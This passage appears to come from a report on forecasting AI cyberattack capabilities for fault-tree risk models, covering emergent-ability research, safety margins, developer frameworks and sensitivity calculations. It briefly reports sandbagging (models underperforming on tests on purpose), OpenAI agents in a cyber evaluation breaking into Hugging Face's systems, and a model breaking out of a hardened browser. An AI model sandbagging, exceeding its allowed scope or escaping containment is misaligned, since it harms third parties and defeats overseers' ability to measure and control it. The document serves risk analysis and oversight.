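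Partial credit is reasonable for arithmetic, where an answer with one wrong digit shows that the model nearly has the method. But in the theft from the first section, criminals who complete every step but the last get no money. A fault tree needs the probability of the complete outcome, so the harsh score is the right one for the top event and for any basic event that consists of several actions. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about policy in general. The measure people care about may itself be discontinuous, and using a smoother one doesn't change that.

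They also report that a smoother measure doesn't always remove the jump. When they scored models on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, by the probability the models assigned to the correct answer, performance still stayed flat and then rose. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the Stanford work didn't fully dispel the notion of emergence.

Still, Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is useful to a forecaster. If per-step success improves smoothly, one can extrapolate it and calculate the probability of completing the whole task, so even a harm that arrives quickly would come with some warning. The forecast for each step must be accurate, because the calculation magnifies errors. If the forecast is 97% per step, give or take 2 percentage points, the probability of completing 20 steps is 54%, with a range from 36% to 82%. The tester must also be able to judge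 partial success. That is easy for a sum with a known answer but harder for a network intrusion, where an intruder can take many routes and an action that looks like progress may lead nowhere.

Some harms come in degrees. A gang that never reaches the payment system may still find customer records to sell. For each top event, the analyst has to decide whether partial success causes damage. If it does, the tree needs a separate branch for that damage, with its own curve, which will start rising earlier than the curve for the complete theft.

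### What happens between loss and a test score

A year after the first paper, Schaeffer was less optimistic about changing the score. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied multiple-choice tests, which should be an easy case because each answer is short. They used five model families and twelve benchmarks, and traced the calculations that turn a model's raw output into a score for each question.

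A language model gives a probability to everything it might write next. To score a multiple-choice question, the tester takes the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, converts it to an ordinary probability, and divides by the total probability of the listed options, so that only those options count. The tester marks the model correct if the correct option has the highest share.

For each question, the researchers measured the correlation between the result at each stage and the models' training computation. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first stage. After the division by the listed options, only 40% did. Converting the result into a right-or-wrong mark weakened the correlation further. The correlation weakened in the same order for most of the benchmarks and model families.

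Forecasting a multiple-choice score requires forecasting the probability a model will give every wrong option as well as the correct one, and the probabilities of the wrong options rise and fall as models grow. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.02 and the most plausible wrong answer 0.01, so it is marked correct. A larger model gives the correct answer 0.04, but it has also learned what makes the wrong answer plausible and gives that 0.05. The larger model is marked wrong even though it has become better at predicting the correct answer.

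The Brier score doesn't solve this problem, because it also depends on the probabilities given to the wrong options. The Stanford group had used it in 2023 to make jumps disappear, but in the newer study it was no more closely related to computation than the probabilities it is based on. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore show that a smooth curve isn't necessarily predictable. This is a reason not to base risk models on extrapolations from multiple-choice results on single questions or short tests, which have too few questions for such errors to average out.

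### More models fill in the curve

Many of the original graphs of emergent abilities showed only about five models, spread over several orders of magnitude of computation. With so few points, a steep smooth curve looks like a jump. Ruan and colleagues, whose observational scaling law compares models by general capability, had many more models and could fill in the gaps.

They took four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. On all four, performance followed a smooth S-shaped curve. They could often predict where the curve would rise using only results from models that did slightly better than guessing.

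With the usual cutoff, the fit for the arithmetic tasks would have included many models that were already nearly perfect at them, which would have made the prediction trivial. Ruan and colleagues therefore lowered the cutoff for these tasks to a quarter of the computation. They also removed a benchmark of school mathematics from the capability measure, in case it tested the same skills, and the predictions were still good.

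This is strong evidence that several famous jumps were steep curves with too few points on them, like the "crashing waves" of the previous section. It helps less with a step at which every model fails. Ruan and colleagues needed some models that scored slightly above chance, and a forecaster has none if the best model scores exactly zero. Two other methods are meant to get information from models that score zero.

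### Counting very rare successes

A score of zero out of 100 may conceal a success rate of 1 in 10,000. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, looked for such successes by letting a model attempt each question until it had succeeded once or twice, or had tried about 100,000 times. If it needed K attempts to succeed r times, the estimated success rate is r/K. They found that success rates followed

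success rate ≈ exp(−c × N^(−a))

where N is the number of parameters and c and a are positive constants. This has the same form as OpenAI's formula for forecasting GPT-4's programming score, with parameters in place of computation.

The formula also fits the figures for three-digit addition. A curve through 8% accuracy at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion gives about 0.6% at 6 billion, consistent with the reported results of under 1%. At 3 billion it gives about 1 in 20,000, which an ordinary test would record as zero but mass sampling would probably detect. This is only a weak check, because two of the reported figures determine the curve, but it shows that the best-known jump in the literature could have been a smooth rise that nobody had measured finely enough.

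Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.03 billion to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the results of a model with 2.4 billion. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, they predicted a success rate of 5.987%, and the model achieved 5.990%. On a task of naming films from emojis, which other researchers had called emergent, they predicted 0.31%, and the model achieved 0.26%.

The larger model, with 2.4 billion parameters, was only 1.6 times the size of the largest one in the fit. Because the researchers increased the training data in proportion, it took about 2.6 times as much computation to train. It still failed nearly all the time. The experiment shows that one can forecast small probabilities, but it didn't include a model that had gone from failing to mostly succeeding.

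Hu and colleagues tested models on eight tasks that required picking up unusual patterns from a few examples. On five of them, success rose faster with model size than the formula allows, and the rate of improvement increased as models grew. The other three were so hard that the smallest models had no successes in 100,000 attempts.

The number of steps in a task can't explain this acceleration. Hu and colleagues proved that if every step follows the formula, a task that needs all the steps improves more slowly than the formula predicts. The easy steps produce the early gains, and the hardest step limits later ones. They suggest instead that a model may have several internal methods for the same task, such as memorizing examples and applying a general rule. The rule may be useless in small models but improve faster with size, eventually becoming the dominant method. A forecaster who fitted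 a curve to the small models would be extrapolating only the gains from memorization. In fault-tree terms, this is like an OR gate with an input that nobody has noticed because it hasn't yet mattered. The idea fits the five curves well, but Hu and colleagues call their test of it superficial, and they didn't try to predict performance on those tasks in advance.

Mass sampling also has practical limits. It doesn't work on multiple-choice questions, where even a useless model is often right by luck, and it requires a quick automatic check of every attempt. Testers can check 100,000 attempts at a coding task by running the code, but having a clerk read 100,000 forged invoices would be impractical.

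### Bringing the jump forward by finetuning

Snell and colleagues found another way to get information from models that fail. Finetuning is extra training on examples of one task. When they finetuned models on a benchmark, the improvement began in weaker models than it did with ordinary prompting, and the more examples they used, the earlier it began. They describe the point at which it begins as a level of training loss, E, which depends on the number of examples, D:

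E = k × (log D)^a + C

where k, a and C are constants. The forecaster finetunes today's models on different numbers of examples, fits the curve, and extends it down to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt. The result is a forecast of the loss at which future models will start to succeed without finetuning.

Snell and colleagues tested this on the public OpenLLaMA models. They fitted the curve to versions of the 3-billion-parameter model saved during training, nearly all of which scored no better than chance when prompted, and compared the forecast with the results of the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models. The forecasts were accurate on all four benchmarks. The researchers then left out the strongest of the small models to see how early the method would have worked.

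| Benchmark | Subject | How far ahead, in training computation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Grammar | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming ability spanned a thousandfold difference in computation, but only for problems that smaller models sometimes solved. If better algorithms and data cut the computation needed sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, they alone would cover a factor of four in only about nine months. Larger training runs would shorten this further.

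The method has had one trial on a harder task, a programming benchmark called APPS, on which even the largest Llama 2 model solved only 0.16% of the problems. Snell and colleagues predicted that a model trained the same way would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 billion to 500 billion, but they had no such model to test the prediction. They also caution that finetuning may help less when an agent has to combine many different skills, as an intrusion requires.

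To use the method on a basic event, a developer would need examples of the harmful step and would have to train a model to be better at it. That may be acceptable inside a secure laboratory. If anyone can download a model, the earlier transition is the relevant one because criminals can finetune the model themselves, and the analyst shouldn't extend the curve back to ordinary prompting.

### The dispute since 2025

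Newer studies make the smooth curves look less dependable, but they don't prove that real discontinuities are common. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reviewed existing data on how task performance changes with scale. A simple scaling law fitted closely in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to the experiment could change the trend completely. Results can also fit poorly because they are noisy, level off or get worse, so a poor fit isn't evidence of a jump. Still, a forecaster who picks a task at random shouldn't expect the regularity that OpenAI found on HumanEval.

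In 2025, Rosie Zhao and colleagues studied the role of chance in training. Developers start training from random numbers, which depend on a setting called the seed. Zhao and colleagues trained small models many times with different seeds and found that on some tasks the models split into two groups, one that had learned the task and one that hadn't. As the models got larger, the share in the successful group changed gradually. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump even though the probability of success had been rising smoothly.

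A forecast for such a task should give the probability of each outcome instead of an average. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the next model will complete a step 80% of the time and a 70% chance that it will complete it 5% of the time. The average, 27.5%, can go into the fault tree as the expected probability for that step, but neither possible success rate is close to it. If several steps depend on the same split, multiplying their averages also understates the probability of the top event, as in the earlier example of the two equally likely futures.

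Researchers still disagree about whether abilities arrive abruptly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that emergent abilities are still hard to predict by extrapolating from smaller models, and extends the discussion to reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), published in October, still describes the suddenness as contested and relies mainly on the papers from 2022 and 2023. Most of the experiments in this dispute used models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, trained only to predict text. Their results may not apply to today's leading models, which also owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning.

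### Telling a steep curve from a real break

A graph with one model at each of a few sizes can't show whether an ability arrived abruptly, because a steep curve and a real break look the same on it. To tell them apart, researchers would have to train models at closely spaced sizes, with several random seeds at each size, and test each model on the complete task enough times to detect very rare successes.

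If the curve is steep but smooth, models sized between those that fail and those that succeed will have intermediate success rates, such as 2%, 10% and 40%. Halving the distance between neighbouring sizes will roughly halve the difference in their results, and models of the same size will perform about equally well. At a real break, the difference between neighbours on either side of it will stay as large however close their sizes are, and no model will have an intermediate success rate. If the size at which the break occurs also depends on the seed, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, some models of the same size will succeed while others fail. Their average success rate will then rise smoothly with size, so researchers have to look at each model's results separately.

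## The case for measuring during training and keeping a margin

No developer is going to train a dozen frontier models of nearly the same size to see how suddenly an ability appears. But a single training run produces many intermediate versions of a model, and developers save copies of these, called checkpoints, which they can test to see what the model can do so far. A developer that tests often, and acts while the model is still well short of a policy threshold, needs to forecast only how much the model could gain before the next test, rather than its score in a year.

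### Shortening the forecast

Forecast errors grow the further ahead a forecast looks. The earlier forecast for a model released a year after GPT-5 had a range of 12 index points, and it assumed that developers would keep training models in much the same way. Reasoning models may have broken that assumption in 2024. Testing a checkpoint avoids this problem because the checkpoint already includes whatever the new training method has added so far.

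People who distrust extrapolation can accept this argument too, because a test of the new model can detect an ability even if older models gave no warning of it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. Test results are also easier to check than forecasts, since an outside assessor can repeat a test today but has to wait until a forecast's date to check it.

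### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its rules for the most advanced models are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted when OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4 were among the leading models.

Developers who sign the Code divide each major risk into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's present level. At the least, signatories carry out a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. They also run lighter tests throughout development, at trigger points they can define by time, training computation or development stage.

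Signatories must also forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution and draw on surveys and pooled forecasts, but they must state their assumptions and uncertainties. If they can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, they must act on it before going further.

When the Code's signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they have to include a safety margin. It must allow for capability gains after the assessment, tests that failed to draw out a model's full ability, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and safeguards that attackers get around. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" but doesn't specify a size. Signatories explain their choice in a report to the EU's AI Office and state the conditions under which their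 reasoning would no longer hold.

The Code's link to fault trees is weaker. Measure 3.3 requires risk modelling with state-of-the-art methods, based on scenarios of how harm could happen, and Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of the harm's probability and severity. But the estimate can be purely qualitative, such as "moderate". Signatories must also justify why their tiers keep risk acceptable, but they can do that in words. A developer could therefore comply without calculating how much the probability of harm rises from one tier to the next.

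### What developers have committed to

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas, including cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, a model at the High level could, for example, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. A model at the Critical level could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a goal. OpenAI must then also have safeguards during development, and the framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified them.

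OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use models. It also commits to starting work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. But its framework covers checkpoints only if OpenAI's forecasts and threat models suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release. If the forecast is too low, OpenAI might skip the test that would have revealed the mistake.

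Google DeepMind builds the margin into its tests. Its Frontier Safety Framework provides for early-warning evaluations, each with an alert threshold meant to flag that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next round of testing. For cyberattacks, the dangerous level is enough help to attackers to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues point out that this level is defined by outcomes, whereas OpenAI's thresholds are defined by capabilities. Google DeepMind therefore needs at least a rough risk model relating test results to harm in order to choose an alert score.

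Anthropic used to require full testing after a fourfold increase in effective computation or six months of finetuning, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). Effective computation is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. By Ho and colleagues' estimates, a sixfold increase adds about 0.3 units of capability, so a fourfold increase adds about 0.23, or 5 to 6 index points. The best models gain that much in about five months, so the two triggers allowed roughly similar amounts of progress between tests.

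Anthropic has since rewritten its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0, in force since February 2026, is built on Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps. Anterola and colleagues report that the new version also dropped cyberattacks as a category. Anthropic still tests for cyber capabilities, but the policy no longer commits it to act on the results.

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks against risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was 34%, for the version of Anthropic's framework before the rewrite. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which makes it hard to judge whether a margin is wide enough. Most frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions like pausing development. The scores reflect written commitments, so a company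 may be more or less careful in practice than its framework requires.

### Working out a margin

A simple margin has three parts:

margin = progress between tests + measurement error + gains from later elicitation effort

Epoch AI estimates that its index has recently grown by about 14 points a year, close to the 13 calculated earlier from Ho and colleagues' data. With tests six months apart, the first term is about 7 points. The other two terms are illustrative. Suppose the measured score could be 3 points too low, and users will find tools and prompts that add another 5 points after the test. The margin is then 7 + 3 + 5 = 15 points.

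In the theft example, a developer who would accept at most a 1 in 100 chance of success had to act at a score of about 143. With this margin, the developer would act at 128, when the chance is about 1 in 5,500. If scores rise 14 points a year, the developer would be acting nearly 13 months before the trend reaches 143. Acting that early is expensive, especially if it means holding back a product that would have been safe for most of the year.

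More frequent tests reduce only the first term:

| Time between tests | Progress between tests | Total margin |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 14 points | 22 points |
| 6 months | 7 points | 15 points |
| 3 months | 3.5 points | 11.5 points |
| 1 month | 1.2 points | 9.2 points |

Testing monthly instead of every six months cuts the margin by about 6 points. The remaining 8 come from measurement error and elicitation, so past a certain point a developer gains more from better tests than from more frequent ones. The 5 points allowed for elicitation may be too few, since on SWE-bench Verified the best public system was the equivalent of 12 points ahead of a simple setup using the same model.

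The formula also assumes that safeguards are ready as soon as the alarm sounds. If they take three months to build, the developer should add another 3.5 points. The rate of 14 points a year is an average across many skills, so if hacking ability is growing faster than general capability, the margin for cyberattacks should be wider.

### OpenAI's cyber designations in 2026

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. The company based this on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September, and the company released the model two days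 later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

Only six months separated February's High designation from the possible Critical one. The High designation was a precaution, so models may have actually reached that level later, which would make the interval even shorter. If a developer tested every six months, its models could have gone from High to Critical without a test in between.

In some ways the approach worked. OpenAI tested the model before release and didn't wait for proof. Acting when a level "cannot be ruled out" provides a kind of margin, because the developer responds when the top of its uncertainty range reaches the threshold, even if its best estimate is lower. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent, including in training. It then had 25 days to gather better evidence before it made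 the designation.

However, the warning left OpenAI too little time to update its rules. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. It was still rewriting the document on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then the company had paused some training for two weeks, and it held back its largest reinforcement learning run until 28 August, when it had new safety and security requirements in place. Outsiders can't easily tell whether these requirements are the standards OpenAI needed under its framework to avoid a halt. A forecast published in February of when a model might reach Critical, like the ones the EU Code requires, could have given OpenAI more time to settle them.

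### What an unfinished model can hide

A checkpoint is usually weaker than the finished model, so a reassuring result halfway through training may be weak evidence about the finished model. The gap is partly predictable, because on the same conversion as before, each doubling of computation adds nearly 3 points. A checkpoint saved halfway through the planned computation should therefore score about 3 points below the finished model, and one saved a quarter of the way through about 6 points below. A developer can add this expected gap to the margin.

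That estimate covers only pretraining. A model that has just learned to predict text may fail a hacking task because it can't follow instructions or use tools, and reinforcement learning can change this quickly. Snell and colleagues' method of briefly finetuning a model on the task would reveal some abilities earlier. Testing again after each stage of training is safer still. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes such a system, in which a model needs a safety review before it can advance to the next stage.

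A capable model might also do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's 2025 framework suggests finding a testing method that overcomes this or using a cautious upper bound on what the model could do. An upper bound widens the margin, but estimating it requires some idea of how much the model is holding back.

### Tests that run out of room

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. As with the benchmarks that SaferAI used, a perfect score doesn't show how far a model's ability exceeds the hardest task. OpenAI also worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two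 previously unknown flaws during the test.

Twenty tasks are too few for a precise score. If a model solved ten of them, a 95% interval for its true success rate would run from about 0.27 to 0.73. If the tasks are equally hard and the steepness is 0.1, that range is about 10 index points either way. Reducing this to the 3 points assumed in the margin would take about 170 tasks.

Developers can reduce the problem by replacing a test while the best models still fail much of it. They can also ask experts to work with the model on real targets, as OpenAI did. In those trials, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. Such evidence is hard to dismiss, but gathering it takes skilled people, and it can't show how far a weaker model was from succeeding. It is therefore better for confirming that a model has crossed a threshold than for warning that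 one soon will.

### The forecast inside the margin

A margin still depends on extrapolation. The 7 points for progress between tests come from extending a trend, just as a forecast for next year does, but a mistake about the trend matters less over a shorter period. If capability is growing at 20 points a year instead of the assumed 14, a forecast a year ahead will be 6 points too low, while the allowance for six months will be 3 points short and the allowance for one month half a point short. The developer also learns from the next test that the rate was wrong.

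Calendar dates are a poor guide when the rate of progress may change. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body, suggests using training computation as a first signal and then comparing the new model with a reference model. Computation is easy to measure but only a rough guide to risk, so the risk estimate has to rest mainly on the comparison.

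Neither method helps much if an ability goes from absent to reliable between two checkpoints. The overall index might rise by 2 points while one step in the fault tree goes from 1% to 80%. To catch that, developers have to test the step itself and look for partial or very rare successes.

### Harm before release

Developers can test a model only once it exists, and by then it may already be able to cause harm. The test itself can also lead to harm, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, so OpenAI had not designated any of the models responsible as Critical, the level at which its framework applies the strictest rules for development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident, along with the early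 evidence about Astra, as a reason to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training.

By November, OpenAI had decided that frontier models should train without live internet access, and it was using its strongest models to look for ways out of the training environment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had also argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

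ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR, an outside assessor, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while another, Goodfire, analyses models as they train. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

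These measures make testing during training safer, but the most important one, containment, has to be in place before the run begins. No checkpoint exists by then, so the developer has to decide how secure the containment should be by forecasting what the model will be able to do at its most capable point in training. Given the earlier forecast of 157 to 169, the developer would need to build containment for a model that scores at least 169, because the first sign that the midpoint of 163 was too low might be a break-in.

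## How an error in the capability forecast changes the fault-tree result

The forecast of 157 to 169 for the next model could be wrong by 6 index points in either direction. The effect of such an error on the probability of harm depends on how steep the success curves are, where the model lies on them and which gates join the steps. Every score, midpoint, steepness and probability in the worked examples below is an illustration, not an estimate of a real risk.

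In these examples, one unit of capability equals 10 index points, and the zero point is arbitrary. A steepness of k = 1 therefore matches the 0.1 per index point in the earlier examples, and k = 4 is four times as steep. Real curves may differ in steepness by about that much, since the yearly gain in log-odds on METR's tasks was 2.5 to 5.5 times that in the MIT study of text tasks.

### Sensitivity of a single step

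Differentiating the logistic curve from the first section gives the change in a step's probability per unit of capability:

dp/dc = k p(1 − p)

The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5, so an error in the score changes the probability most at the midpoint. Dividing both sides by p gives the proportional change:

d ln p/dc = k(1 − p)

The proportional change in a probability p is largest when p is close to 0, well below the midpoint. With k = 4, if a model turns out one index point better than forecast, a probability of 0.01 rises to 0.015, 0.5 rises to 0.6, and 0.9 rises to 0.93. The rise from 0.5 is the largest in percentage points, but the rise from 0.01 is the largest in proportion, at nearly half the original probability.

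If success becomes 1.5 times as likely, expected damage also rises by half, so proportional errors matter when estimating damage. The error in percentage points matters more when judging whether a particular attack will probably work.

If the curve has a ceiling L, (1 − p) becomes (1 − p/L) in both formulas. The probability of a step near its ceiling therefore barely changes with the score, even if that probability is only 0.5.

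### Three steps and one score

The probability P of an AND gate's output is the product of its inputs' probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of theirs. Differentiating that sum gives

d ln P/dc = Σ kᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

An OR gate's output fails to occur only if all its inputs fail to occur, so 1 − P is a product too:

d ln(1 − P)/dc = −Σ kᵢpᵢ

All the terms in each sum have the same sign, so the effects of an error in the score add up.

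Suppose a harm has three steps, each with a midpoint of 1, and the steps are independent for any given capability score. The forecaster predicts a score of 1 but could be wrong by 0.5 (5 index points) in either direction.

| Gate and steepness | Score 0.5 | Score 1 | Score 1.5 | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND, k = 1 | 0.054 | 0.125 | 0.24 | 4.5 |
| AND, k = 4 | 0.0017 | 0.125 | 0.68 | 403 |
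| OR, k = 1 | 0.76 | 0.875 | 0.95 | 1.2 |
| OR, k = 4 | 0.32 | 0.875 | 0.998 | 3.2 |

The central forecast is 0.125 for both AND gates, but that number alone doesn't show how much more uncertain the forecast is with the steeper curves. The forecaster knows the probability to within a factor of about two with the flatter curves, whereas with the steeper ones the harm could be anywhere from nearly impossible to more likely than not.

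The factor of 403 comes from a short formula. If the forecast score is at the midpoint and the error is d, one step's probability is 1/(1 + exp(−kd)) at the high end and 1/(1 + exp(kd)) at the low end. The first divided by the second is exp(kd). For n such steps in an AND gate,

highest P / lowest P = exp(nkd)

With n = 3, k = 4 and d = 0.5, the factor is exp(6), or about 403. Doubling the forecast error squares the factor, to about 163,000.

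The formula holds only for a forecast at the midpoint. If the forecast score were 0 instead of 1, with the same error of 0.5 and k = 4, the AND result would vary by a factor of about 112,000, but its highest value would be only 0.0017.

For a defender who has to block all three routes, the chance of success falls from 0.68 to 0.0017, the same factor of 403. The OR gate looks steadier because its probabilities are already high.

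Analysts should also be careful about how finely they divide a path, because the formula depends on n. Splitting the same attack into ten steps, each with k = 4 and its midpoint at the forecast score, would give a factor of exp(20), or nearly 500 million. The factor would be that large because the analyst gave each small step the steepness that belonged to a larger one, not because the attack became more sensitive to capability. Analysts can check for this error by measuring how fast success on the whole path changes with capability and confirming that the steps together reproduce that rate.

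### Why uncertainty changes the expected probability

The 0.125 in the table is the probability of harm if the forecast score is exactly right. The expected probability, averaged over the scores the model might have, can be quite different. *On the method of discrete probability distributions in risk and reliability calculations* (1981) recommends calculating with probability distributions instead of single numbers. It adds that practical calculations have to simplify those distributions, for example by using a limited number of values.

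Three values are enough to show the effect. Suppose the forecaster gives the score of 1 a weight of one half, and 0.5 and 1.5 a weight of one quarter each. With k = 4, the expected result for the AND gate is

0.25 × 0.0017 + 0.5 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 0.683 = 0.234

This expected result is nearly twice 0.125, because a high score adds 0.56 to the probability while a low score subtracts only 0.12. With k = 1, the two changes are closer in size, and the expected result is 0.136. For the OR gate, forecast error lowers the expected result. At k = 4 it is 0.766, below the 0.875 at the forecast score, because a probability that high can rise only a little but can fall a lot.

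An analyst can easily lose this effect by averaging each step's probability over the three scores before multiplying. Each average is 0.5, and the product of the three is 0.125 again. A Monte Carlo simulation that draws a separate score for each step has the same error. It also gives only a 1 in 64 chance that the harm is more likely than not, because all three draws have to be high. With one shared score, that chance is 1 in 4.

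Nuclear engineers call this problem the state-of-knowledge correlation. If analysts estimate the failure rate of several identical pumps from one set of data, any error in the estimate applies to all the pumps. The NRC warns in its guidance that ignoring this leads analysts to underestimate both the mean risk and its uncertainty. Analysts should group such events and use the same draw for the whole group in each run of the simulation. For an AI fault tree, this means drawing one capability score per run and reading each step's probability from that step's curve at that score. The simulation in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* takes the benchmark score as given, so a forecaster would have to add this draw.

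The NRC treats common cause failure as a separate matter and wants analysts to model both. The same distinction applies to the theft. Using a shared score for the steps accounts for the forecaster's uncertainty about the AI model. But a company's old software and careless staff make every step easier, so the steps may not be independent even if the forecaster knows the score exactly.

Analysts also tend to drop unlikely paths to keep a tree manageable, and the NRC notes that they can drop the wrong ones if they ignore the correlation. Suppose the forecast score is 0.5, with k = 4 and the same error and weights as before. The AND result at that score is 0.0017, so an analyst who drops any path below 0.01 would drop this one. But its expected probability is 0.032, about 19 times as high, because the model might score 1.

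### What low scores leave open

These calculations assume that the analyst knows the curves, but different curves can fit the same results from the flat bottom of a curve. The next table shows two curves with k = 2 that nearly agree at low scores.

| Score | Ceiling 1, midpoint 3 | Ceiling 0.5, midpoint 2.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
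| 4 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Far below the midpoint, a logistic curve with ceiling L is almost the same as an exponential one:

p ≈ L exp(−km) × exp(kc)

Forecasters can estimate the steepness k and the value of L exp(−km) from results in that range, but not the ceiling L and the midpoint m separately. Halving the ceiling and lowering the midpoint by (ln 2)/k, which is 0.35 here, leaves that value unchanged. At a score of 1, a tester would need about 1.8 million attempts before the difference between the original curve and the one with the halved ceiling reached two standard errors. At a score of 2, about 2,700 attempts would be enough, but the model already succeeds more than one time in ten at that score. If all three steps of an AND gate followed the original curve, the probability of harm at a score of 4 would be 0.68. If they followed the curve with the halved ceiling, it would be 0.10.

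This is a general problem with S-shaped curves. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) studies curves that rise over time, such as the spread of a technology or the total cases in an epidemic, but the mathematics is the same when capability replaces time. Early data are very useful for estimating the initial growth rate but provide very little information about the ceiling or the midpoint. One family of curves in the paper grows purely exponentially until it reaches half the ceiling, so even an infinite number of perfect measurements before that point couldn't reveal the ceiling.

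Choosing a standard formula doesn't solve this. Three exact measurements determine a logistic curve, but they don't show that the true curve is logistic, so the fitted curve's precision is spurious. Sandberg and colleagues point out that early adopters of a technology may behave differently from everyone else, in which case the early data contain no information about later adopters. Crime could work the same way. If one company in ten has weak security, an AI model's first successes will mostly be against those companies and may be little help in predicting when it will succeed against the others.

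The errors also tend to run in one direction. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, reports that fitting programs make an S-curve level off as early and as low as possible. Noisier data make the bias worse. The review also describes a study that used 35,000 fits to simulated data to tabulate the uncertainty in each constant, depending on how much of the curve the data cover. When Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic, the estimated turning point stayed close to the date of the forecast until the real turning point arrived. In a harm forecast, a ceiling that is too low leads to an underestimate of the harm from capable models, which matter most.

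*Forecasting* advises choosing the fit with the highest ceiling, which is a sensible precaution but doesn't tell the analyst what the ceiling is. It is better to estimate the ceiling from other evidence. For example, a bank's records may show what share of fraudulent transfers it stops when a skilled human thief has made no mistakes. With the ceiling fixed, the analyst only has to estimate the steepness and midpoint from the low scores.

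### No successes in 100 attempts

If a model never succeeds, testers have no nonzero score to fit, but they can still calculate the highest success rate reasonably consistent with the result. If the true rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n, so no successes in 100 attempts is compatible with a rate as high as about 3%.

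That sounds reassuring, but the next model may be one unit more capable, which multiplies the odds of success by exp(k).

| Failures in a row | Highest plausible rate now | One unit later, k = 1 | One unit later, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 8% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.8% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.08% | 1.6% |

With k = 4, testers can't rule out from 100 straight failures that the next model will usually succeed. To keep the limit at 3% for a model one unit more capable, they would need about 270 straight failures if k = 1 and about 5,300 if k = 4. They would also need to know k, which they can't estimate from a test with no successes. They should use a high value of k until they have evidence from similar tasks that the curve is flat.

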